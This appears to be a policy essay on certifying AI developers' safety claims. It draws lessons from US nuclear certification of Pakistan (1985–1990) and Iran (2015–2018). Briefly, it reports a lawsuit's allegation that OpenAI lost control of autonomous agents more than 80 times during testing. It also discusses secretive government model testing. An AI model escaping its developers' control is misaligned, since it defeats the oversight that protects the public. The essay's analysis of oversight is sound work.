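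SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law excuses a statement made in good faith if it was reasonable under the circumstances. This is a little stricter than asking only whether the signer believed the statement, since a sincere belief can be unreasonable. An executive who had ignored repeated warnings from the testing team would have trouble meeting the reasonableness requirement.

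Under federal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement on a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction can already go to prison for up to five years, whether or not the statement was under oath. The usual maximum for perjury is also five years, so Jayapal's penalty of perjury would add less than it seems to, although it might make executives read the document more carefully.

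These laws are a poor fit for the White House Accord because the accord consists mostly of promises. A company that says in September that it will hire an auditor, and then doesn't, has broken its word, but it has lied only if it never meant to hire one. If the company wrote to the Commerce Department in January that an auditor had started work, that would be a statement of fact, and a prosecutor could bring a case if the company knew it was false. The government would get more from the accord if it asked each company for such a letter after every deadline.

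The rules for government contractors are tougher. Under the False Claims Act, a company that deliberately avoids learning the truth, or recklessly disregards it, counts as knowing that its claim was false. It can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties, and a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf can keep up to 30 percent of the recovery. If S. 5601 became law, a contractor could face such a suit over a false recertification that mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Pentagon bill may therefore guard better against wilful ignorance than the bills that cover the whole industry.

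California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is testing what a state can do with older laws. On 16 November he sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleging among other things that the company had misled people about the safety of its development and testing. The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own admissions. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. His office had served an investigative subpoena in October, and such a figure is much easier to get with a subpoena than from a published safety framework.

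The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, though. The state also wants the company to change its practices and surrender profits from the alleged misconduct, which could hurt it far more. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

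If the state wins, companies could become more careful about what they claim, but they could also disclose less. A developer that discloses 80 failures gives prosecutors far more to ask about than one that keeps poor records. Legislators could counter this by setting lighter penalties for companies that report incidents promptly and heavier ones for those that conceal incidents or fail to look for them.

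### Secrecy about government testing

The federal government tests some models before release, so an official would not have to rely entirely on companies' statements. But outsiders can learn very little about the tests. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up what Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* calls a voluntary vetting regime for advanced models. The order called for a framework giving the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about it.

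The secrecy has grown over the year. In May the Commerce Department removed a section describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Also in June, the department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. CAISI seems to have tested at least one of them beforehand, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

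Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knows the exact questions in a hacking test can train its model to do well or badly on them, and a published list of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. The government also has to protect trade secrets if it wants companies to keep volunteering their models. None of these reasons applies to basic facts about the process, such as which companies take part, what kinds of danger the testers look for, how long they get with each model and how often they find something serious.

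Without those facts, a certificate based on the tests would be of little use to Congress or a foreign government. "Our testers found no prohibited capability" could mean that a skilled team spent a month on the model or that someone ran a standard set of questions one afternoon, and outsiders could not tell which. One possible compromise, based on the State Department's arms-control reports, is for officials to publish the findings and put sensitive evidence in a classified annex for Congress.

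Companies have recently revealed more about government testing than the US government has. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with this summer's models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. The British institute may have found more because it has nearly six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, or CAISI's findings may have been kept secret.

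California keeps a good deal confidential too. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's public records law. But from January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incident reports with the companies' identities removed. Readers will see roughly what has gone wrong across the industry, but they won't be able to check it against any particular company's statements.

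## Pakistan, 1985 to 2001: certification tied to military aid

No official has yet had to certify an AI developer when an honest answer could have serious consequences, but two American presidents faced a similar decision about Pakistan. Ronald Reagan certified four times, and George H. W. Bush once, that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Each certification kept aid going to a country the United States needed for the war against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In 1990 Bush did not certify, and most of the aid stopped.

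### The earlier rules

Congress had already tied aid to nuclear conduct in two laws, summarised in Hathaway's *Confrontation and Retreat*. The Symington Amendment of 1976 prohibited most aid to any country trafficking in uranium enrichment equipment outside international safeguards. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, typically to less than 5 percent for power reactors and usually to about 90 percent for bombs. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 cut off aid to countries that, among other things, exploded a nuclear device, unless the NPT recognised them as nuclear powers.

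President Jimmy Carter suspended aid to Pakistan under the Symington Amendment in April 1979, after American intelligence found that the country was secretly building an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In January 1980 Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being", according to Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option*. The Reagan administration then persuaded Congress to allow a waiver of the Symington Amendment for Pakistan until 30 September 1987. Aid would still stop if Pakistan tested a weapon.

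Pakistan could now enrich uranium without losing aid, as long as it did not set off a bomb. In 1982 Reagan tried to set stricter limits by privately warning General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, that the United States would end aid if Pakistan took certain steps, such as assembling or testing a device. American officials called these limits "red lines". They had little faith in Zia's denials. According to Dawn, Vernon Walters, whom Reagan sent to confront Zia that year, reported that Zia either did not know about the nuclear programme or was a "superb and patriotic liar".

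In September 1984 Reagan added another limit, asking Zia by letter to keep enrichment at or below 5 percent. The declassified documents in Burr (2015), *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, show that his advisers disagreed about how firmly to word the request. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid. Reagan wrote only that higher enrichment would have "the same significance" as crossing the other red lines. In his reply, Zia denied any intention to make a bomb and did not mention the 5 percent limit.

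### What Congress asked the president to certify

The Pressler Amendment of 1985 barred aid and military sales to Pakistan in any fiscal year unless the president certified in writing during that year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the proposed aid would "reduce significantly the risk" that it would come to possess one. The amendment did not define "possess" and gave the president no power to waive the cut-off.

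The statement about possession was a factual claim that could be false on the day the president signed it. The statement about risk was a forecast. In making it, an administration that wanted to send aid was in effect certifying that sending aid was a good idea, so this statement was never the obstacle. According to *Pakistan and the F-16's* (Pressler, 1995), the letters that accompanied all five certificates contained the same passage, which described the security relationship and aid as "the most effective means available" for dissuading Pakistan from acquiring the bomb.

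Senator Larry Pressler, for whom the amendment is named, called it a compromise without which Congress could have ended aid to Pakistan in 1985. It allowed the United States to keep supporting the Afghan war while setting a point at which aid would have to stop.

In the same year Congress passed the Solarz Amendment, which cut off aid to any non-nuclear country that illegally exported, or tried to export, American goods that would contribute significantly to making a bomb. The cut-off applied only if the president determined that the goods were for that purpose, and he could waive it. So if the president signed nothing, the Pressler Amendment ended aid but the Solarz Amendment did not.

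### The five certificates

Reagan signed the first certificate on 25 November 1985. In June 1983, a State Department memo had reported "unambiguous evidence" of a Pakistani weapons programme. When the memo became public, the Los Angeles Times (1992) described the continued aid as an apparent violation of the law. The memo does not show a violation, because a country can work on a bomb for years before it has one. In August 1984, a senior US intelligence officer reported that Pakistan was at least two years from producing enough material for a weapon, and if he was right, the 1985 certificate was true.

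The second certificate, of 27 October 1986, is harder to judge. A newspaper article in CIA files, The Black Vault's *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, reported that Reagan had signed it despite intelligence of "dramatic progress" toward a weapon. Pressler's chronology of the programme cites a 1986 *Washington Post* article about an alleged Defense Intelligence Agency report. According to that article, Pakistan had tested the high explosives for a bomb in September and had enriched uranium to 93.5 percent. The reported enrichment went far beyond the limit in Reagan's letter, though neither step amounted to having a bomb. Aid to Pakistan continued.

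In July 1987 US customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, and a special steel for enrichment centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) gives the fullest account of what followed. In August Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that the United States had information that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 percent. Zia laughed off the charge and said the Americans "will have to accept my word".

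The Symington waiver expired in September, and aid deliveries were not due to restart until December. In November George Shultz, the secretary of state, recommended that Reagan certify. Adelman asked him to wait, arguing that leaving the aid in doubt would press Pakistan to stop enriching uranium and smuggling parts. The administration had a reason to hurry because Congress was preparing to vote on a six-year, $4 billion aid programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Clear Path for Aid to Pakistan*. Reagan signed on 17 December, the same day a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts.

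By the time Reagan signed again, on 18 November 1988, the *New York Times* had reported that US government sources believed Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for four to six bombs. Zia had told American visitors that year that Pakistan's capability was "good enough to create an impression of deterrence". He died in August. According to *The News International*, a CIA document written four days after the certificate reported that Benazir Bhutto, who was about to become prime minister, had assured the generals that she would not slow the programme.

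Bush signed the last certificate on 5 October 1989. His CIA director, William Webster, had told a Senate committee that year that Pakistan was clearly "engaged in developing a nuclear capability". Both statements could be true, since a country can be developing a bomb before it has one. According to Mother Jones' *Political Intelligence*, a senior Pakistani official admitted in 1992 that the country had been able to assemble a weapon by 1987. If so, the last three certificates, or at least the last two, were accurate only if being able to assemble a bomb did not count as having one.

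### What "possess" meant

Pakistan argued that it did not possess a bomb because it had not assembled one. Pressler replied that by this logic a country could own hundreds of weapons as long as it left the last screw loose on each. He also pointed out that the United States had stored its own bombs in separate components in the 1950s, when nobody doubted that it was a nuclear power.

By Pressler's account, even the State Department accepted that a country could possess a bomb without having assembled it. The deciding question for the administration seems to have been whether Pakistan had the parts, especially the cores (the shaped pieces of uranium metal at the centre of a weapon). *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), an archive's description of a confidential British document, covers talks held after aid had stopped between Pakistani officials and a visiting American official, Reginald Bartholomew.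 The Pakistanis said they had met two of the three American conditions for a new certificate, including an end to the production of highly enriched uranium, but that domestic politics prevented them from meeting the third, which was to destroy their cores and other bomb components. Bartholomew replied that the president could not sign while the cores existed.

On this reading, a president could certify a country that had enough enriched uranium for several bombs but would have to refuse once it had shaped the metal. The distinction is defensible, but an annual certificate based on it could soon become false without American officials knowing. Shaping the metal may take only weeks, and they had no inspectors at Kahuta to see what happened to the uranium. A certificate that Alder possessed no system for attacking power grids would have had the same weakness, because Alder could have turned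 its programming model into such a system with two days of fine-tuning.

In 1994, Congress passed a sanctions law that defined a nuclear explosive device as one designed to produce a nuclear explosion, "whether assembled or disassembled". This definition would have ruled out Pakistan's reading, but it would not have settled how many parts a country needed to have a disassembled bomb.

### The waivers of January 1988

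After Pervez was convicted, the administration had to decide whether to make a finding under the Solarz Amendment. State Department lawyers had wanted the president to have as much discretion as possible over when to make one. Representative Stephen Solarz, the amendment's sponsor, said Congress had meant the president to act as soon as he believed, on the balance of the evidence, that the illegal conduct had occurred. Adelman worried that the lawyers would "lawyer their way around" the law.

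On 29 December 1987 Morton Abramowitz, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote that the smuggling network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". On 15 January 1988 Reagan formally found that the goods were for use by Pakistan "in the manufacture of a nuclear explosive device". He then waived the penalty and also the Symington Amendment, for which Congress had approved a new 30-month waiver.

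The White House argued in its statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that cutting off aid would damage American strategic interests, destabilise South Asia and probably fail to stop the nuclear programme. It also cited Pakistan's promise to end illegal purchases in the United States. The Solarz waiver covered only past conduct, so new smuggling could have required another decision.

Within a month, Reagan had certified that Pakistan did not possess a bomb and had found that it was buying materials to make one. Aid continued after both. The waiver probably made the second finding easier to make, because he could report the smuggling without losing an ally. He had no such option under the Pressler Amendment, where an unfavourable finding would have ended the aid. But the evidence also differed, since a public trial had made the smuggling very hard to deny, while the evidence about possession was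 secret.

Some officials wanted more in return for the waiver. Adelman had proposed making the Solarz finding but leaving the waiver undecided until January, to keep up the pressure. Norman Wulf, who ran the agency after him, suggested waiving the penalty if Pakistan changed its purchasing practices. Representative James Leach had complained in July that the law put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". He preferred smaller penalties, such as a partial aid cut.

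### Richard Barlow and the briefings to Congress

Members of Congress could judge the certificates only if the intelligence agencies shared what they knew. Richard Barlow, an analyst who tracked Pakistan's programme at the CIA and later at the Pentagon, came to believe that officials were misleading Congress.

Barlow's best-supported complaint concerns a secret briefing on 22 July 1987. General David Einsel, the senior intelligence officer for nuclear proliferation, answered a House subcommittee's questions about Pakistan, and Barlow openly contradicted him. The Senate later asked the Court of Federal Claims to examine how the government had treated Barlow. In *Barlow v. United States*, hearing officer Bruggink concluded that Einsel's testimony was "materially incorrect", although the CIA later corrected it in writing. A CIA supervisor who attended the briefing believed the error was not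 accidental, and the government did not try to defend the testimony at trial.

Barlow's suspicions about another briefing, in July 1989, were less well founded. He had not attended it, and Bruggink found that the CIA's witness had answered truthfully but hesitantly, because Solarz was asking about intelligence that the witness was not free to discuss in that room. Secrecy rules could therefore leave the subcommittee with an incomplete picture even when nobody lied.

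In August 1989 the dispute moved to a proposed $1.4 billion sale of F-16 fighters. The Pentagon prepared testimony for Congress stating that the aircraft could not deliver nuclear weapons without substantial technical data from the United States. Barlow told his superiors that he doubted the testimony was truthful. On 4 August, two days after the hearing, his supervisor gave him notice of dismissal. Barlow resigned from the post before the notice took effect and moved to temporary work elsewhere in the department.

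The supervisor cited unfinished work and a "near obsession" with Pakistan. He also wrote in an internal memo that he was concerned Barlow intended to discuss the July 1989 briefing with House staff. Inspectors general from three agencies found no reprisal, but GAO's *Inspectors General* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, concluded that their evidence did not fully support that finding. Bruggink decided in 2002 that Barlow had suffered no injustice and noted that Barlow's account had changed over the years. Bruggink did not have the briefing transcript or other evidence that the intelligence agencies withheld as state secrets, and the supervisor had died before the trial.

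The Federation of American Scientists writes that investigators ultimately corroborated Barlow's allegations about Pakistani smuggling and official efforts to conceal it. The book *Deception*, which Mother Jones (2007) quotes, goes further and alleges that State Department officials repeatedly lied to Congress and tipped off Pakistan about American sting operations. Bruggink's report supports the narrower claim that Congress received seriously wrong information at least once, five months before Reagan certified Pakistan again.

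### Why Bush did not certify in 1990

The simplest explanation for the refusal is that Pakistan already possessed a nuclear explosive device. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said in a 1991 television interview that Pakistan had machined six nuclear warheads in July 1990. His claim fits what Pakistani officials later told Bartholomew about their cores, and Pakistan's foreign secretary spoke publicly about the cores in 1992.

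Another explanation is that the United States no longer needed Pakistan as much. Mother Jones, drawing on *Deception*, links the cut-off to the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. Wulf had warned in December 1987 that without real nuclear restraint, the relationship probably could not survive the end of the war.

The dates suggest that the Soviet withdrawal alone did not end certification. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and Bush certified Pakistan nearly eight months later. In April 1991 he also urged Congress to drop the certification requirement, which suggests he had not simply been waiting for an excuse to end the aid. He probably stopped certifying in 1990 because of new evidence, and the end of the Soviet war made it easier to act on that evidence. Nobody can know whether Reagan would have refused to certify on the same intelligence in 1986, when Pakistan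 was a main supply route for the Afghan resistance.

### From the cut-off to the waiver of 2001

When the new fiscal year began on 1 October 1990 without a certificate, most aid and government arms sales to Pakistan stopped. The United States withheld 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered. Pakistan had paid about $650 million for 17 of them, and American military credits had paid for the other 11. Pakistan's contracts also made it liable for the cost of storing equipment it could not collect.

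The cut-off was far from complete. Pressler, defending his law against the charge of inflexibility, listed what continued: aid already in the pipeline, food aid, joint military exercises, and licences for commercial arms exports, including spare parts for Pakistan's existing F-16s. In 1994 the Commerce Department approved $96 million in exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, about three times the amount approved in each of the previous three years.

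Congress loosened the law with the Brown Amendment of 1995, without requiring the president to make any new finding about Pakistan's weapons. The U.S. Code's *22 USC 2375* now required the annual certificate only for military aid and equipment, with exemptions for purposes such as fighting drugs and terrorism. The United States could also deliver military equipment that Pakistan had ordered before October 1990, except the F-16s.

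India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. President Bill Clinton imposed Glenn Amendment sanctions on each country within two days of its first test. *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 2001) notes that no president had used this provision before. Both governments had announced their tests, so Clinton did not have the room for interpretation that the word "possess" had given Reagan.

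The Glenn sanctions were severe, and the law gave the president no way to end them, so Congress soon had to provide one. In July it exempted agricultural credits, one day before Pakistan closed bidding on a large wheat order that American farmers wanted to fill. In October it let Clinton waive many of the remaining sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it gave the president power to waive all of them indefinitely, including those under the Pressler Amendment.

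George W. Bush used this power on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. To lift the military and export sanctions, he had to certify only that applying them "would not be in the national security interests of the United States" (Bush, 2001, *Memorandum on Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan*). He did not have to make any claim about Pakistan's weapons. Some aid restrictions remained because a separate law penalised Pakistan for its 1999 military coup.

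### Restraint or legal cover

The best evidence that the certificate restrained Pakistan comes from comparing two limits. Pakistan went far beyond the 5 percent limit on enrichment, which carried no automatic penalty. Possessing a device would have ended aid by law, and there is no firm public evidence that Pakistan had made bomb cores before 1990. One would expect this pattern from a government going as far as it could without losing the aid.

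It is also what one would expect if the programme simply took until 1990 to get that far. Pressler himself thought aid had very little to do with Pakistan's decisions not to assemble or test weapons. China had reportedly supplied a proven design, bomb material was scarce, and a test would have given India a reason to start an arms race. Pakistan may not even have shown much restraint, and the last certificates may have been false. According to a German memo that a French magazine published in 1990, a British official was convinced in 1987 that Pakistan already had "a few small" nuclear weapons.

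The case that the certificates served as legal cover is stronger for the rest of the programme. Pressler observed that Pakistan made its most important nuclear advances when American aid, which he put at $5 billion in total, was at its highest. The certificates allowed the administration to continue the aid while Pakistan crossed limits that Reagan himself had set, and to describe it as a way of preventing the bomb. They did not cause the advances, which began before 1985.

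Pakistan told Bartholomew that it had ended production of highly enriched uranium, so stopping the aid seems to have achieved something that the certificates had not. Pressler credited the sanctions. But Pakistan kept the cores it had already made and tested weapons eight years after the cut-off.

Any judgment of the Pressler Amendment depends largely on what Congress would have done without it. If Congress would have ended aid in 1985, as Pressler thought possible, the amendment gave Pakistan five more years of American aid while its nuclear programme matured. If Congress would have kept renewing the Symington waiver with no condition except a ban on testing, the amendment ended most aid about eight years earlier than Pakistan's nuclear tests would have.

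## Iran, 2015 to 2018: refusing to certify a state that inspectors found compliant

Reagan and Bush certified Pakistan despite the doubts of some of their own officials. In October 2017, by contrast, President Donald Trump refused to certify Iran, although international inspectors had reported that it was keeping its nuclear commitments. The law allowed this because Congress had asked the president to certify both facts about Iran and a judgment about American policy in the same document.

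### A deal that ran on waivers

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement is formally called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The relief began in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps.

President Barack Obama could cancel sanctions that presidents had imposed by executive order, but other sanctions were in laws that only Congress could repeal. For those, he relied on temporary waivers that the laws allowed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017), the administration had to renew some waivers every 120 days and others every 180 days or six months. If a president did nothing, the waivers would expire and the sanctions would return.

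Reagan's 1988 waivers spared Pakistan a penalty for smuggling, even though he had formally found that the smuggling took place. Iran's waivers were the reward it had been promised for complying. A president could withhold the next waiver whether or not Iran cheated, so the reward was never secure for more than a few months.

### What the president had to certify

Congress had passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* two months before the deal. Under it, the president had to determine at least every 90 days whether he could certify all of the following:

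- Iran was transparently, verifiably and fully implementing the agreement.
- Iran had not committed a material breach, or had cured any that it had committed.
- Iran had taken no action, including covert activities, that could significantly advance its nuclear weapons programme.
- Suspending sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to Iran's measures to end its illicit nuclear programme, and "vital to the national security interests of the United States".

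The conditions on implementation, breaches and weapons work concern Iran's conduct. Inspectors could settle much of the first two by measurement, but an official would also need intelligence to rule out covert work. Inspectors could not settle whether sanctions relief was proportionate or vital, because two officials could agree on every fact about Iran and still disagree about that.

Even the factual conditions left some room for judgment. Under the Act, a breach was material if it substantially helped Iran's nuclear programme, shortened its path to a weapon, or undermined the purposes of the agreement. Any lesser departure was "noncompliance".

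A missing certificate gave Congress a fast way to restore sanctions on Iran, whereas it had ended aid to Pakistan automatically. Party leaders in either chamber had 60 days to introduce a bill whose wording the Act prescribed. A committee had ten of its chamber's working days to report the bill before losing control of it. Members could not amend the bill, and debate could last no more than two hours in the House and ten in the Senate. The Senate could pass it by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The president could still veto it.

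The Act also required purely factual reports. The president had to pass on credible information about a potentially significant breach within 10 days, then decide within another 30 whether it was material. If it was, and Iran had not cured it, Congress could use the same fast procedure. He also had to report on Iran's compliance every 180 days, including any covert nuclear work and any delay of more than a week in giving inspectors access. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action* (2015) noted that these regular reports triggered no action in Congress.

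### The certificates of April and July 2017

The Obama administration had certified in December 2015 that suspending sanctions was proportionate and vital (U.S. Department of State, *Certification Relating to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2015). Iran had not yet completed the steps required for sanctions relief to begin, so the administration was judging the deal itself more than Iran's compliance with it.

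Trump had promised during his campaign to leave the deal, but his administration certified twice. On 18 April 2017 Rex Tillerson, his secretary of state, told Congress in his *Letter to House Speaker Paul Ryan* (2017) that all the conditions were met. In the next paragraph he announced a review of whether suspending sanctions was vital to national security, although he had just certified that it was. In a public statement quoted by Fortune (2017), Tillerson described the certificate as a finding that Iran was "compliant through April 18", without saying that he had also endorsed the sanctions relief.

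Before the next deadline, four Republican senators urged Tillerson not to sign. Their letter, *Cotton and Colleagues Urge Tillerson Not to Certify Iran Compliance* (2017), listed alleged violations, including excess heavy water, too many advanced centrifuges and illicit purchases reported by German intelligence. The senators also argued that, even apart from these violations, the relief was not vital, because Iran was sponsoring terrorism and developing missiles. They added that withholding the certificate would not by itself threaten the deal.

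Tillerson certified again on 17 July, and the State Department notified Congress of sanctions waivers the same day. According to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, July 27, 2017* (2017), Trump had resisted until Tillerson and other senior officials persuaded him. Trump told the *Wall Street Journal* a week later that, if it had been up to him, he would have declared Iran non-compliant 180 days earlier. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had recently told Congress that Iran was meeting its commitments.

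On 14 September the administration extended sanctions relief again and announced new sanctions on 11 people and organisations. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Quarterly Updates for (16 Aug 2017 — 15 Nov 2017)* calls this approach "waive and slap".

### The refusal and the inspectors' figures

On 13 October Trump announced that "we cannot and will not make this certification". According to the White House transcript, he based the refusal on the condition that sanctions relief be proportionate. He did not use the Act's procedure for reporting a material breach.

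The IAEA issued *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2017) six weeks before the refusal and its next report on Iran one month after it. The main figures hardly changed between the two reports.

| | Limit | August 2017 | November 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes | 111.0 tonnes | 114.4 tonnes |
| Enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | 88.4 kg | 96.7 kg |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | Within limit | Within limit |
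| Basic centrifuges installed at Natanz | 5,060 | Within limit | Within limit |
| Evaluation of undeclared activity | None | Ongoing | Ongoing |

The last row is a gap in the inspectors' findings, because the agency had not yet drawn its broader conclusion about Iran. Certifying that Iran had done no covert weapons work therefore meant relying partly on American intelligence, as Tillerson presumably did in July.

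The inspectors reported what they had measured but did not issue a verdict on compliance. According to the Congressional Research Service, each government decides for itself whether Iran is complying. But Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, came close to a verdict on the day of the refusal, when he wrote in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments and that inspectors had visited every location they needed to.

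### The administration's argument

Trump accused Iran of breaking the deal. He noted that it had twice exceeded the limit on heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a country make plutonium. Iran went over the limit by less than a tonne each time, both in 2016, and exported the excess. In an interview reprinted in The Iran Primer's *Trump Speech on Iran*, Tillerson was asked whether Iran was in technical compliance or had committed violations, and replied that "the answer is really both". He explained that Iran had broken limits and then corrected the problem, and he worried that it kept testing how far it could go.

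Trump also claimed that Iran had intimidated inspectors into not using their full powers, and that its officials had vowed to keep them out of military sites. Amano's statement does not fully rebut these claims, because inspectors could have visited everywhere they "needed" to without asking to enter a military site. The IAEA had not reported whether it had asked.

His better argument was that the deal gave Iran too much sanctions relief for too little restraint. Important limits on Iran's nuclear programme would expire within years, while Iran had received much of its money at the start. Someone could accept every figure in the IAEA's reports and still agree with him. The argument was weaker for the relief that depended on waivers, since the United States could stop renewing them.

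Much of the speech was about terrorism, missiles and Iran's wars in the region, which Trump said violated the "spirit of the deal". The condition he cited was that sanctions relief be proportionate to Iran's *nuclear* measures, and these matters have little to do with that. They are more relevant to whether the relief was vital to American security, the point the four senators had emphasised.

The Act permitted the refusal. One speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives (2017) hearing that month argued that Trump could withhold the certificate even if Iran was in full compliance, and the text supports this. The president could issue the certificate only if he could attest to every condition, and one of them called for his own judgment.

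### The critics' reply

Critics mostly questioned whether refusing to certify would achieve anything. In *Trump's Goals for Decertifying Iran Deal Remain a Mystery* (2017), Sokolsky and Miller thought Trump wanted Congress to pass terms that Iran would never accept and then bring the Europeans along, a plan they considered unlikely to work. In *What's Next for the Iran Deal* (2017), Emma Ashford of the Cato Institute called the speech a largely empty gesture with potentially dangerous consequences.

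Some of Trump's officials had doubts about leaving. Ten days before the speech, his defense secretary, James Mattis, told lawmakers that staying in the deal was in the interest of national security, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Tillerson Won’t Say if State Wants to Stay in JCPOA* (2017). European governments shared many of Trump's concerns about missiles and regional wars but wanted to deal with them separately. The Act already treated such issues separately, stating Congress's view that American sanctions for terrorism, human rights abuses and missiles would remain in place under any deal.

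Germany's foreign minister worried that other countries might consider acquiring nuclear weapons if they saw such agreements being destroyed. I think this is the most serious objection for anyone designing a certification system, because a state has less reason to accept inspections if it can pass them and still lose what it was promised.

### From refusal to withdrawal

At first the refusal changed little. The Congressional Research Service had predicted in September that Iran would probably keep to the deal if Trump withheld the certificate but renewed the waivers, and it did. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, dismissed Trump's speech as "baseless allegations and insults" but promised to continue complying, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

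Republicans controlled both chambers, so they could have restored sanctions without Democratic votes. Trump did not ask them to do so. He instead supported a bill that would have made the limits on Iran permanent in American law. That bill would have had to pass under the Senate's ordinary rules. Congress let the 60 days run out without using the fast procedure.

On 12 January 2018 Trump renewed the waivers again, and in a White House statement he called this "a last chance" for European allies to agree on changes. The shortest waiver would last 120 days, until 12 May. This gave him a deadline he could use to put pressure on the Europeans, which his refusal to certify had not.

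Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May, four days before that deadline. His memorandum, *Ceasing United States Participation in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, ordered officials to restore the sanctions within 180 days. It mentioned the heavy water violations of 2016 and Iran's statements about military sites, but did not allege that Iran was currently exceeding any limit on nuclear material. Trump made a disagreement over policy sound like a finding of fact, writing that he did not believe sanctions relief was in the national interest and that "I will not affirm what I know to be false".

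Britain, France and Germany promised to keep implementing the deal. Rouhani promised the same, provided Iran still received its economic benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2018). Iran stayed below the limit on enriched uranium for about another year, then exceeded it in July 2019. Nobody can know whether Iran would have kept to the limit if the waivers had continued, but it had warned in the text of the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

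### Separating the finding from the policy

Tillerson had to explain on television that Trump's refusal was a decision under an American law, not a decertification under the deal itself. Many readers took it as a finding that Iran had cheated. UPI's *Trump won’t certify Iran’s compliance with ‘one-sided’ nuclear deal* reported that he would not certify that Iran was complying, and even The Iran Primer, a specialist publication, wrote that he had "decertified Iran's compliance".

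Members of Congress had better information because they also received the factual reports, but the Act did not require the president to state which condition had failed. Trump chose to explain his refusal in a speech. If he had let the deadline pass without comment, the missing certificate could have meant that Iran was building a bomb, that American intelligence was uncertain, or that the president disliked the deal.

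The policy condition did have the advantage of letting Trump refuse to certify without formally accusing Iran of a material breach. If the Act had contained only factual conditions, he would have had to sign a certificate he hated or contradict the inspectors, and his remarks in July suggest he might have been tempted to contradict them. Reagan had faced the opposite temptation over Pakistan, which was to certify against the evidence.

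Congress could have kept this advantage by requiring two documents. The first would be an official's report, due by a fixed date, answering yes, no or unable to determine for each factual condition. The second would be the president's decision on whether to continue the relief, with reasons. Trump could then have ended the waivers while leaving on record an official finding that Iran was within its limits, though he might still have pressed officials to change it.

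An AI law could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose an official had to certify both that Alder had trained no model with more than 10²⁵ operations and that its government contracts served the national interest. If the official issued no certificate, nobody outside the government could tell whether Alder had broken the limit or was only in a dispute with the White House.

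## How waivers work and what they do to honesty and deterrence

Reagan's waivers of January 1988 let him report Pakistan's smuggling without cutting off aid to the country. The wording Congress chooses for such a power partly determines whether it makes official findings more honest and how much it weakens deterrence.

### The parts of a waiver clause

US law bars much aid to a country's government after soldiers overthrow its elected leader. Congress added a waiver to this rule in the 2023 fiscal year, and the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) prints the clause in full. The secretary of state may waive the restriction "on a program-by-program basis" after consulting other agencies, but must certify to the appropriations committees that the waiver is "in the national security interest of the United States".

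Many other laws give the waiver power to the president, who can often delegate it. William Burns, a deputy secretary of state, signed the State Department's *Waiver of Restriction on Assistance to the Central Government of Niger* (2013) under delegated authority. Delegation puts the decision closer to people who know the facts, but it helps the president avoid blame. Legislators who want a waiver to be politically risky can require the president to sign it personally.

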